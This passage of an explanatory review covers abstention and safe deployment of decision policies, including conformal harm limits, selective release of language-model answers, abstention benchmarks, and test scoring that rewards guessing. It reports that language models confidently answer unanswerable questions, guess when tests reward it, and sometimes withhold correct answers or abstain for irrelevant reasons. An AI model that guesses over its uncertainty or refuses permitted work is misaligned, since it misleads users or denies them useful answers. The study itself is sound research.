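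The result is weaker when the bonus is small or when most patients in the records received the same treatment. Halving *p* doubles the bound. In the two-drug hospital, only 10% of older patients received B, so κ is 0.1 and the bound is 25 times as large as in a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss.

The guarantee applies to the average over future patients from the population that supplied the records, and it assumes no hidden confounding. It also requires that the fallback actually provide the bonus. If the fallback does no better than a coin toss, the proven shortfall is again of order 1/√*n*. If each patient's probability of receiving each treatment is unknown, the algorithm has to estimate it, which adds further error.

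The bonus can also protect against some kinds of distribution shift. Suppose the outcomes of the two treatments may have changed by at most ten points in total since the data were collected. A policy that chooses one treatment could lose all ten points, while a coin toss would lose at most five on average. Sawarni and colleagues show that preparing for the worst such change is equivalent to setting *p* at five points. The policy then abstains where the estimated effect is below ten points, because the change could cancel an effect that small.

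For actual use, they replace each abstention with the baseline treatment and test the resulting policy against the baseline on separate records. They repeat this for several bonus sizes and release the first policy that passes. The assumption about coin tosses then affects only which policies are tested.

In simulations, the procedure released a policy worse than the baseline in no more than 5% of runs, as intended. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often, and larger ones on average, than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement. It also did better at that size than a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimate, but the simpler method did better with 500 records or fewer. One likely reason is that the abstaining algorithm splits its training records once more and divides δ among five tests, which makes improvements harder to confirm when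 there are few records. Small hospitals would therefore benefit least from this version, though they might have the most use for abstention.

So far, the framework handles only a choice between two treatments. Sawarni and colleagues also list as an open problem how to make it efficient for common types of policy, such as decision trees.

### A limit on harm that nobody can observe

Jin and Egami define the harm rate as the probability that a new person receives the treatment and does worse than they would have without it. In their method, conformal policy learning, the user sets a limit α on this rate, and the method decides for each person whether treatment is safe enough. If α is 5%, the treatment will harm at most 50 of 1,000 new people on average.

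The method first trains a model to predict outcomes, then checks its predictions against other records. In a simple version, the policy computes a p-value for each new person from past patients who received the treatment:

p-value = (1 + number of treated patients who did badly although their predicted outcome was at least as good as the new person's) / (1 + number of treated patients)

The policy treats the new person if the p-value is at most α. Suppose α is 5%, and nine of 199 treated patients did badly although their predictions were at least as good as the new person's. The p-value is (9 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 5%, so the policy treats the new person. With 15 such patients, the p-value would be 8%, and the policy would not treat the new person.

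This works even if the predictions are poor. Suppose all 200 people, including the new one, received the treatment, and those who did badly were ranked from best to worst predicted outcome. The policy treats a new person who would do badly only if they rank in the top ten. Since the new person comes from the same population as the others, each of the 200 is equally likely to rank in the top ten. The probability that the new person is treated and does badly is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%.

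This simple version is too cautious, because some patients who do badly with the treatment would also do badly without it. Untreated patients provide another limit, since the treatment can only harm people who would do well without it. For people with given characteristics, the probability of harm is therefore at most the smaller of two figures:

- the share who do badly with the treatment
- the share who do well without it

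The full method estimates which of the two figures is smaller for each kind of person. It uses past treated patients where the first is smaller and past untreated patients where the second is smaller.

In the 60/40 example, both shares are 40%. If the policy can't tell the patients apart, a limit of 5% allows it to treat at most one in eight, because 40% of one eighth is 5%. That is appropriate for the treatment that harms 40%, but for the one that harms nobody, it gives up 17.5 of the 20 points that treating everyone would gain.

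When patients differ in recorded ways, the policy can rank them by expected benefit divided by possible harm and treat those with the highest ratios. Jin and Egami prove that, as the predictions approach the truth, no other rule with the same worst-case harm limit achieves a better average outcome.

For data from a randomised experiment, the limit on harm holds with any number of records and any prediction model, provided the outcome has only two values and new people come from the same population as the experiment's participants. The limit applies to the average over all the data sets the experiment could have produced, so a policy learned from an unlucky one may exceed it. It also applies to the population as a whole, so most of the harm could fall on one group unless the user calibrates the policy separately for each group.

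With records of ordinary practice, the guarantee is only approximate, though it becomes more accurate as the number of records grows. It requires no hidden confounding and a correct model of either who received treatment or how patients responded. In simulations where both models were wrong, the harm rate could exceed the limit, but only moderately.

Like the "deployed and unsafe" guarantee for factory controllers, the limit becomes weaker as the policy abstains more often. If the policy treats only 100 of 1,000 people, a 5% limit allows it to harm 50 of them, or half of those treated. Treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the limit, even if the treatment harmed all of them.

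Jin and Egami compared their method with three others in simulated experiments with 500 to 2,000 records and a harm limit of 10%. Their method's harm rate stayed close to 10%, while the others exceeded the limit by a wide margin. One of the others simply maximised the average outcome, and another assumed that people who do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it. This assumption was false in the simulations because Jin and Egami made harm as common as the observable results allow. The simulations therefore don't show how that method would perform where its assumption holds.

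### AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami also applied their method to a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed in and rated how strongly they believed it. They then had a conversation with an AI model, which was either meant to change their minds or neutral. The original study found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average.

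Jin and Egami counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome. By this measure, the treatment harms a person who would score below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. They set a harm limit of 2.5%, learned policies from 80% of the participants, and applied them to the remaining 667.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
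|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal policy, best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal policy, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

The policy that aimed for the best average outcome left out 62 of the 667 people, about 9%. Leaving them out lowered the estimated harm rate from 3.9% to 2.5% and the rate of good outcomes by two points. The harm estimates are cautious because they count everyone the treatment might have harmed. But the 2.5% has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the sample is too small to confirm that the policy stays within the limit.

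The harm rate also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50, the treatment counts as harmless for a person whose belief would be 60 after the neutral conversation and 90 after the persuasive one, because both scores are above the cutoff.

### Errors among released answers

A hospital may care more about the error rate among the decisions it acts on than about the share of all cases that end in harm. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, limit this error rate for language models that run inside a single organisation and keep learning during use. In their example, a hospital requires that at most 5% of the answers it releases fail an automatic check for errors such as wrong doses. The limit must hold for this hospital's own answers at every point in time, not just on average over many hospitals or a whole year.

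The method scores the model's confidence in each answer and considers 15 possible thresholds for release. For each threshold, it keeps a running number that starts at 1. The number rises slightly when an answer that meets the threshold passes the check, and falls more sharply when one fails. If a threshold lets through too many errors, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the threshold is safe. Because there are 15 thresholds, the method requires the number to reach about 490 instead. It then uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified and abstains on every answer until one does.

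The hospital may have to wait a long time before it releases its first answer. With a 5% limit, the paper's formula requires more than 2,200 answers in a row without an error. A higher limit or a less strict standard of proof would shorten the wait.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the error rate among released answers always stays below the limit plus a margin. Ignoring constants and a slowly growing factor, the margin after *N* released answers is 1/√*N*. After 100 answers, it is still ten percentage points, twice the hospital's limit, so the proof offers little protection early on. The proof also assumes that more confident answers are wrong less often and that the model's reliability doesn't change too quickly.

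Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods on medical, legal, financial and scientific questions. Theirs was the only one that met their safety criterion in every setting and still released answers. But the guarantee covers only errors that the automatic check can detect. For example, if the check covers only doses, an answer that gives a permitted dose of the wrong drug counts as correct.

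## Does the system know when it should abstain?

A policy abstains when some number crosses a threshold. This protects patients only if the number crosses it in the cases that would go wrong. Often it doesn't, because the number usually comes from the same data, and sometimes the same model, as the decision.

### Three signals and how each can fail

The most common signal is the model's predicted probability, which Chow's rule uses. It measures how strongly the model's formula favours one answer, whether or not the data contain similar cases. The earlier drug cured 60% of patients at 10 mg and 70% at 20 mg, and nobody has received a larger dose. Logistic regression fits both figures exactly and predicts that 90% will recover on 50 mg and 99% on 100 mg. A policy that abstains when the predicted probability is below 80% would approve the untested 100 mg dose but refer patients at 20 mg, for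 which records exist.

A designer can also train several models, or sample several answers from one model, and have the system abstain when they disagree. This exposes errors that vary from model to model, such as those caused by small samples, but not an error that every model learned from the same data. In the earlier example with hidden severity, the drug raises survival by five points, but in the 200 confounded records, survival is 19 points lower among treated patients. If an analyst trains ten models on random resamples of those records, there is about a 99% chance that all ten will estimate that the drug lowers survival.

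A language model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from a small language model. All eight answers matched on 746 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

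Counting votes can mislead even when the sources are independent, because a rule that requires two votes treats two out of three the same as two out of six. In an example from *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026), a condition is present in 20% of cases, and each source reports it 90% of the time when it is present and 20% of the time when it isn't. If two out of three sources report the condition, its probability is about 39%. If two out of six do, its probability is about 0.1%, because the other four did not report it.

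A third signal is distance from the training data, such as how far a patient's measurements lie from those of the most similar past patients. Distance would flag the 100 mg dose, but it misses changes that don't show up in the measurements. Suppose a hospital uses last year's patients to set a threshold at which 5% of accepted decisions are wrong. This year, a resistant strain causes 30% of the infections, and decisions about those patients are wrong half the time. Their recorded measurements look the same as before, so their distance from past patients doesn't change. The error rate among accepted cases rises to 18.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%), while the calibration records still show 5%.

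Updating the model can make a calibration set obsolete in the same way. Khosravi and Huo point out that each update changes both the confidence scores and the underlying errors, so a guarantee calibrated on the old version doesn't apply to the new one.

Some systems use recent prediction error as the signal instead. *CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tests a controller that follows a planner's advice only if the planner's model has predicted well. On a simulated pendulum, the controller never used the planner, and a development version that did use it scored 34 to 54 points worse. But this is weak evidence for the signal, because the final design also switches the planner off for any task with more than two possible actions, and the pendulum has five.

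### Error rate against decision rate

To judge a signal, one varies the threshold τ and calculates two figures at each setting:

decision rate = Pr(confidence ≥ τ)

error rate = Pr(decision is wrong, given confidence ≥ τ)

If the signal is useful, a plot of the error rate against the decision rate shows errors falling as the system decides fewer cases. The curve would be flat if the system abstained at random. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases.

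| Minimum confidence | Cases decided | Wrong decisions | Decision rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% |
| 80% | 700 | 56 | 70% | 8% |
| 90% | 400 | 16 | 40% | 4% |
| 99% | 50 | 1 | 5% | 2% |

A developer could truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate, but at that setting it decides only 50 of the 1,000 cases and leaves the rest to somebody else. The 2% error rate is also uncertain, because one error in 50 decisions is compatible with a true rate above 10%.

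A system's abstention rate is equally uninformative without data on its errors. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared language models with physicians as graders of clinical answers. The two models whose grades came closest to the physicians' never abstained. According to the study, a higher abstention rate would not prove that a model abstains when it should. Showing that would require curves like the one above and a check that errors are more common among the cases where the model abstains.

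### A better average and a worse group

A curve for all patients can hide a group for whom abstention makes decisions less accurate. In the hypothetical example below, a model decides only when its confidence is above a threshold.

| Group | Patients | Correct without abstention | Decided with abstention | Correct among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 757 (84%) | 470 | 450 (96%) |
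| Small | 100 | 40 (40%) | 33 | 11 (33%) |
| All | 1,000 | 797 (80%) | 503 | 461 (92%) |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by 12 points but lowers it by 7 points in the small group. In that group, the model is wrong most often when it is confident, so abstaining when it is unsure removes its better decisions.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found such effects in five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models abstained more. Accuracy in the worst-performing group fell steadily in one dataset and moved up and down in three. In the fifth, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases, but accuracy in the next-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%.

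The X-ray models had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because they may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

Jones and colleagues also worked out when abstention helps a group. They give each case a margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, abstaining more raises accuracy when the model is right on more than half of the group's cases and lowers it when the model is right on less than half.

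This suggests improving the model's accuracy on the weak group before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on their worst group instead of on average, which made accuracy similar across groups. Abstention then helped every group. But this training method requires a group label for each training case, which many datasets lack.

Another approach is to certify groups separately. Wang and colleagues certify questions with unanimous votes separately from those with divided votes, because a threshold that is valid on average can be badly wrong within each type. Doing the same for groups of patients would require calibration data from every group. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate at one threshold is below 5%, a hospital needs at least 59 decided cases with no errors. If ten groups share the 5% risk of a wrong certificate, each group needs at least 104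 such cases.

### What a cautious system can't find out

A system might try to improve its judgement by acting in unfamiliar cases and learning from the results. Liaw and Plaut (2026) prove two limits to this in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In their model, each case is a point, and its distance *D* from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The system can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means following an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss can be any size. Committing is beneficial at the origin, and its reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with making the better choice every time.

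**Committing without regard to unfamiliarity can lead to infinite expected regret.** Suppose committing at distance *D* earns 1 − *L* × *D*, which is *L* × *D* − 1 less than abstaining. The expected regret from committing on the first case is then at least *L* times the average distance, minus 1. The average distance can be infinite. For example, let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. Later successes can't make up for this, because regret is never negative on any case. The result also holds if the system has some fixed positive probability of committing regardless of distance.

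This expected loss is finite if the distances have a finite average, but a few extremely unfamiliar cases can still make it very large.

**If every case is far from familiar cases, no method can learn when committing is safe.** Suppose the system faces *T* cases, all at distance *T* from the origin. Committing always earns 1 in a harmless world, but earns 1 − *L* × *T* in a harmful one. The two worlds look the same at the origin, and abstaining earns 0 in both, so the system has the same probability *p* of ever committing in either world.

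In the harmful world, the first commitment adds *L* × *T* − 1 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least *p*(*L* × *T* − 1). In the harmless world, a system that never commits misses out on *T*, so the expected regret is at least (1 − *p*)*T*. With *L* = 1 and 1,000 cases, these lower bounds are 999*p* and 1,000(1 − *p*). Whatever *p* is, at least one of them is about 500 or more. This minimum grows in proportion to *T*, so the average regret per case doesn't shrink as cases accumulate.

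The second proof works because abstaining gives no information about the reward from committing. If a hospital refers every patient with a rare disease to its doctors, it sees how the doctors' treatments turn out but never learns how the policy's treatments would have turned out. To learn that, it needs outside information, such as results from a trial.

Liaw and Plaut also propose an algorithm for less extreme situations. It commits only within a region around the origin, and only where past results don't show that committing is harmful. The region is larger when more cases are expected. If all cases come from one fixed population, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. But the data needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements. With ten levels per measurement, two measurements give 100 combinations, and ten give ten billion.

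### How well language models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, with questions that had no known answer, lacked essential details or rested on false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem has no solution, yet often answer it anyway.

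Models show similar failures on medical exam questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from the questions and gave the models an option to abstain. Human reviewers considered abstention appropriate for 78% of the altered questions they judged. When a model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. Adding the option to abstain generally raised the models' uncertainty more than removing the key details did.

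Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On MedQA, the models still chose a wrong option in 55–81% of cases. A prompt that stressed safety lowered this rate from about 70% to 48% on average. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it became less accurate on questions that did have a correct answer.

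Handler and colleagues also tested written conversations. When a question lacked context but mentioned nothing alarming, the models gave specific advice too early in 73–96% of cases, compared with only 5–36% when the question suggested an emergency. The models thus reacted to signs of danger much more reliably than to missing information.

Newer models did much better in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a wrong option in 6–18% of MedQA questions without a correct answer, and in 10–20% of questions without the patient's history. These figures come from 100 questions, and a run with 300 gave similar results. On a second set of 200 medical questions, however, the models chose a wrong option in 25–41% of cases after Afrasyab removed the correct answer. Afrasyab also listed abstention among the answer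 options and told the models that it might be correct, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models. *CLEAR* (2026) found that abstention depends heavily on how the "don't know" option is worded, and that only 4 of 17 models responded logically when researchers added this option.

Some apparent abstention has little to do with missing evidence. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports a test in which a language model dated events in 1,000 clinical notes. The test was meant to hide clues about time, and the model abstained on 67% of the notes. However, 579 of the notes kept their full text and only had a notice added, and the model abstained on all of them. It abstained on just 21% of the other 421, which contained a masking token. This suggests that the model responded mainly to the notice.

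Free-text answers raise a further problem, because someone has to judge whether they are cautious enough. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, but the figure was 30% when three other companies' models judged them. In a sample of 50 replies from all four models, the automated judges accepted 66–84% as suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. Handler and colleagues also used language models to judge free-text replies, so their figures for conversations may be too favourable.

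Wang and colleagues propose a way to check unanimous answers. Their system searches for evidence against the answer, shows it to the model and samples eight new answers. Wrong answers changed in 14–27% of cases and correct ones in 3–6%. The system also checks whether the reasons given for the eight original answers support one another. With an error limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. At these rates, the system would prevent about 63 of the 100 errors among all 746 unanimous answers but withhold about 270 correct answers.

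### Do tests reward guessing?

In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI argued that common tests encourage models to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows 70 of 100 answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 30, it scores 70 points and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages 77.5 points and 22.5 errors. Developers who compete on such scores will therefore prefer the model that guesses.

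As a remedy, they proposed penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in advance. If a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is three points for *t* = 75%. The model that guesses then scores 10 points on average, while the one that abstains still scores 70.

The results of Kirichenko and colleagues fit this argument if reasoning training rewards correct final answers and gives no credit for abstaining. But a penalty can only discourage low-confidence errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times would probably still give it under the new rules. Someone also has to choose the threshold *t*, and a value that suits a quiz may be far too low for a drug dose. If the penalty is too high, the model may withhold useful answers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in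 Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) warns that training for reliable abstention can reduce how often a model answers well-defined questions.

Giving explicit credit for abstention during a test doesn't reliably make models abstain either. In Afrasyab's altered MedQA questions, abstaining was the correct answer and the prompt invited it, yet the models still failed to abstain in up to about a fifth of cases. The argument about incentives could still hold, because those models may have learned to guess during training.

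### Monitoring after release

A calibration set can become outdated, so a hospital needs to keep testing the system during use. Repeating an ordinary test has the same drawback as retesting a refused policy. The running number that Khosravi and Huo use for released answers avoids this drawback, so the hospital can check that number after every answer.

For an unsafe threshold, the number behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is fair or favors the house. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were above 5%, a gambler who stopped at 20 would have more than 1 on average (0.05 × 20 = 1), which is impossible in such a game. So the chance of passing an unsafe threshold is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks.

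The guarantee holds while the model keeps changing, provided that each update happens between answers and uses only past information. But it weakens if the model's reliability declines, because the operator has to add an allowance for drift to the error limit. With a limit of 5% and an allowance of three points, the hospital's guaranteed limit rises to 8%, plus the margin for chance.

For larger changes, Khosravi and Huo describe a version that discards its old evidence at fixed times and resets the number to 1. Each restart adds another chance of a false pass, so the number must reach a higher value. With 15 thresholds, that value is about 49,000 in the tenth period instead of 490. At a 5% error limit, reaching it takes about 3,900 answers in a row without an error instead of 2,200. After each restart, the hospital releases no answers until a threshold qualifies again.

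The method can recover from such a pause because an automatic check also examines the answers the hospital withholds. A treatment policy has no equivalent check, so while it abstains, the hospital gets no direct evidence that the policy has become safe to use again.

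## When is refusing worse than deploying?

Refusing a good policy leaves every patient with existing practice, and some will do worse than they would have under the new policy. These losses are hard to see because nobody knows whom the policy would have helped, whereas a hospital that deploys a bad policy can count the patients who did badly under it. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, adds that wrongful rejections of drugs are often permanent, because doctors stop using a rejected drug and so produce no data that could correct the mistake. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries too much about approving bad drugs and too little about withholding good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

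### Four criteria for one decision

Suppose that 60% of a hospital's patients recover under existing practice. Under a new policy, 80% will recover if it works as its developers hope, but only 50% if the records they relied on were misleading. The hospital estimates a 70% chance that the policy works.

| Choice | Policy works | Policy fails | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
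| Refuse | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| Deploy | 80% | 50% | 71% | 50% | 10 points |

Regret is how much worse the hospital's choice turns out than the best choice it could have made had it known the truth. The regret is 20 points for refusing a policy that works and 10 points for deploying one that fails.

- **Expected value** favours deploying, by 71% to 60%.
- **Worst case**, also called maximin, favours refusing, because 60% is better than 50%.
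- **Minimax regret** chooses the smallest of the largest regrets, so it favours deploying.
- **Improvement with high probability** favours refusing if the hospital wants to be 95% sure, because it is only 70% sure. (The release tests described earlier are similarly strict, though their 5% limit applies to the procedure, not to a single policy.)

The verdicts change with the probability that the policy works.

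| Chance that the policy works | Expected value | Worst case | Minimax regret | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuse | Refuse | Deploy | Refuse |
| 70% | Deploy | Refuse | Deploy | Refuse |
| 96% | Deploy | Refuse | Deploy | Deploy |

Worst case and minimax regret don't use the probability, so they give the same answer in every row. The 95% rule uses the probability but not the size of the gain or loss. A policy with a 96% chance of raising recovery from 60% to 61% and a 4% chance of killing everyone meets the 95% standard, although its expected recovery rate is below 59%.

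In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) makes the same complaint about the statistical tests used to decide whether a new treatment replaces an old one. By convention, these tests allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of missing a better one. The theory behind the tests doesn't justify this imbalance or account for how much patients lose from either mistake.

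One can defend the imbalance by holding that causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it, but it helps to state how much worse. In the first table, deploying has an expected gain of 14 points (70% of 20) and an expected loss of 3 points (30% of 10). A hospital that counts each lost recovery as heavily as four gained ones should still deploy, because the weighted loss is 12 points.

The worst-case rule favours existing practice here only because its result is certain. If a resistant strain might cut recovery under existing practice to 40%, and recovery under the new policy could not fall below 50%, the rule would favour the new policy.

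### When waiting is worth its cost

A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and chooses the option with the highest expected value. On this view, uncertainty alone is no reason to keep the baseline. If the hospital must make a final decision and no further evidence will arrive, by this reasoning it should choose the new policy, at 71%, over the baseline, at 60%.

Waiting can still be better if new evidence might change the decision. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 such patients a year for ten years, and a small trial would show after one year whether the policy works. The hospital would then use the policy only if it works, so the expected recovery rate after the trial would be 74% (70% of 80 plus 30% of 60).

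| Plan | Expected recoveries in ten years |
|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 6,000 |
| Deploy now, no trial | 7,100 |
| Wait for the trial, then decide | 7,260 |
| Deploy now, run the trial alongside, then decide | 7,370 |

Waiting loses 110 recoveries in the first year and gains 30 in each of the other nine, or 270 in all. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* states the general rule. When a decision is irreversible, delay with a trial is better than adoption without one if the expected value of the trial's information exceeds its expected cost, including the loss to patients who miss the new treatment in the meantime. If a better treatment will replace this one after four years, waiting gains only 90 recoveries, fewer than the 110 it loses, so the hospital should deploy at once.

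The last plan in the table is best if the hospital can reverse its decision and the trial is still possible after deployment. Often the trial is no longer possible, because patients and doctors may refuse to let chance decide who gets a treatment that is already generally available. In *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016) therefore distinguish four decisions: approve, approve while research continues, allow only within research, and reject. They recommend allowing a treatment only within research, even if it looks worthwhile, when general approval would prevent a valuable study and future patients would lose more than current patients would gain.

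Unrecoverable costs are another reason to wait. If the policy needs new equipment, a hospital that deploys now pays for it even if the policy fails, while one that waits pays only if the policy works. In the example, waiting becomes better than deploying alongside a trial once the equipment costs about as much as 370 recoveries are worth. For medical devices, Rothery (2017) notes that frequent small improvements and learning by users also complicate the timing. A trial of this year's version may provide little evidence about next year's.

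Claxton and colleagues' framework can also favour releasing a treatment whose expected effect is negative. Some evidence, such as data on rare side effects, may only emerge once the treatment is in wide use. If that evidence is valuable enough to outweigh the expected loss, they recommend approval with research.

All these calculations need a probability, and Manski objects that a planner may have no good basis for one. Without a trial, though, the hospital only needs to judge whether the policy's chance of working is above one third, because deploying then has the higher expected value. Someone who puts the chance at 50% and someone who puts it at 90% can therefore agree to deploy. If one estimate is above one third and another is below it, the Bayesian approach doesn't settle the dispute.

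### Treating a fraction of the patients

Manski prefers minimax regret for such cases, and with that criterion a hospital can often do better than choose one treatment for everyone. Suppose it gives the new policy to a randomly chosen fraction *d* of patients. If the policy works, the regret is 20 × (1 − *d*) points, and if it fails, 10 × *d*. The first figure falls as *d* grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at *d* = 2/3. The largest regret is then 6.7 points, compared with 10 for treating everyone. In general, the fraction is

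*d* = (*U* − *b*) / (*U* − *L*)

where *b* is the known value of the baseline, and *U* and *L* are the highest and lowest values the new policy might have.

Giving the new treatment to a random fraction of patients also works as a trial on the whole patient population. Manski proposes recalculating the fraction *d* for each new group of patients as results come in. In his example, patients with a deadly disease live on average for 3.5 of the next five years under the old treatment. The new treatment will turn out to give them an average of 4.3 years, but the planner initially knows nothing about its effect.

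| Year | Possible average survival with new treatment | Share who get it | Average survival of that year's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–5 years | 30% | 3.74 years |
| 1 | 0.90–4.50 | 28% | 3.72 |
| 2 | 1.78–4.42 | 35% | 3.78 |
| 3 | 2.64–4.36 | 50% | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.48–4.32 | 98% | 4.28 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 4.30 |

If the planner had kept everyone outside a small trial on the old treatment until the five-year results were in, the first five groups would have averaged 3.5 years.

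The rule also behaves oddly in this example. In the first year, 10% of patients on the new treatment die, compared with 20% on the old one. A Bayesian would normally take that as good news, yet the share of patients given the new treatment falls slightly. This happens because the rule depends only on the ends of the range, and those deaths lowered the upper end. And at the start, the rule gives 30% of all patients a treatment that might kill all of them within a year. Laboratory studies and small early trials would narrow the range before that point, but the result still depends on somebody deciding which disasters are impossible.

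A Bayesian would usually give everyone the treatment with the higher expected value, and a worst-case planner would keep everyone on the old one. Neither has a general reason to divide patients between the two. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of equal treatment may also forbid dividing them. In the hospital example, such a ban would raise the largest regret from 6.7 to 10 points. A lottery gives all patients the same chance, but some will get the worse treatment, and a court or welfare office may find that hard to justify.

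### Pre-trial release in Wisconsin

Courts can rarely experiment with different rules for similar people, so they have reason to consider worst-case methods. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies one to a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person before trial on a signature bond or require cash bail. The system adds points for a violent current offence, pending charges and earlier convictions, with an extra point if a person charged with a violent offence is 20 or younger. Anyone with four or more points gets a flag that warns the judge of a raised risk of violent crime.

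The data came from an experiment on 1,891 first arrests that randomized whether the judge saw the system's output. The judge saw it in 948 cases. But a fixed rule flagged everyone with five points and nobody with three, so we can't learn from the records what happens when the judge sees the output for someone with five points and no flag. The usual weighting method fails here because it would have to divide by a probability of zero.

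Ben-Michael and colleagues instead assume that the system's effect on violent crime changes only gradually from one score to the next, which limits how bad the unobserved outcomes could be. Their method then picks the rule with the best worst case, as Kallus and Zhou's method for hidden confounding does, so it keeps the old rule if every alternative might do harm.

If a violent crime counts as less than 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raises the existing threshold from four points to six, which removes 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it keeps the threshold at four. The switch at 11 implies that, in the worst case the method allows for, removing a flag would raise the risk of violent crime by about nine percentage points (1/11).

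The method removes the flags because it counts each one as a harm, and if violent crime has a low weight relative to a flag, even the worst possible rise in crime wouldn't outweigh that harm. Their removal therefore doesn't show that they are useless. Many people would consider a violent crime more than 11 times as bad as a warning to a judge, although a warning that leads to needless detention is a serious harm. The results also use a confidence level of only 80%, and the method protects against a worse average outcome but not against harm to particular groups.

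In the rest of the system, the method found less to change:

- New point values differed from the old ones only if a violent crime counted as less than five times as costly as a flag. They mostly gave less weight to earlier violent convictions.
- When Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the cost of cash bail instead of the cost of a flag, no new rule was a safe improvement at any confidence level above zero. The system had little effect on the judge's decisions or the defendants' behaviour, so the estimates were too uncertain.
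- The method also kept the table that turns two other risk scores into advice on bail, unless a violent crime counted as no worse than advising bail. For some scores, the records contained only two or three cases with bail advice.

The worst-case method can keep the old rule without evidence that it works. If some flags lead to needless detention, the method allows this to continue, and more years of records under the same rule won't reveal it. An experiment that randomly withheld some flags from people with four or five points would show whether this is happening.

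### When the fallback is weaker than it looks

Existing practice can be so harmful that delaying a new policy does more harm than most mistakes in deploying one. If only 45% of patients recovered under existing practice, the new policy in the first table would be better whether it worked or not, but it could still fail a release test on a small sample. In the earlier example, a policy with an average improvement of eight points failed such a test with 400 records and would have passed with about 1,870. If the improvement is real and the hospital collects the other 1,470 records under existing practice, about 118 fewer patients will recover than under the policy.

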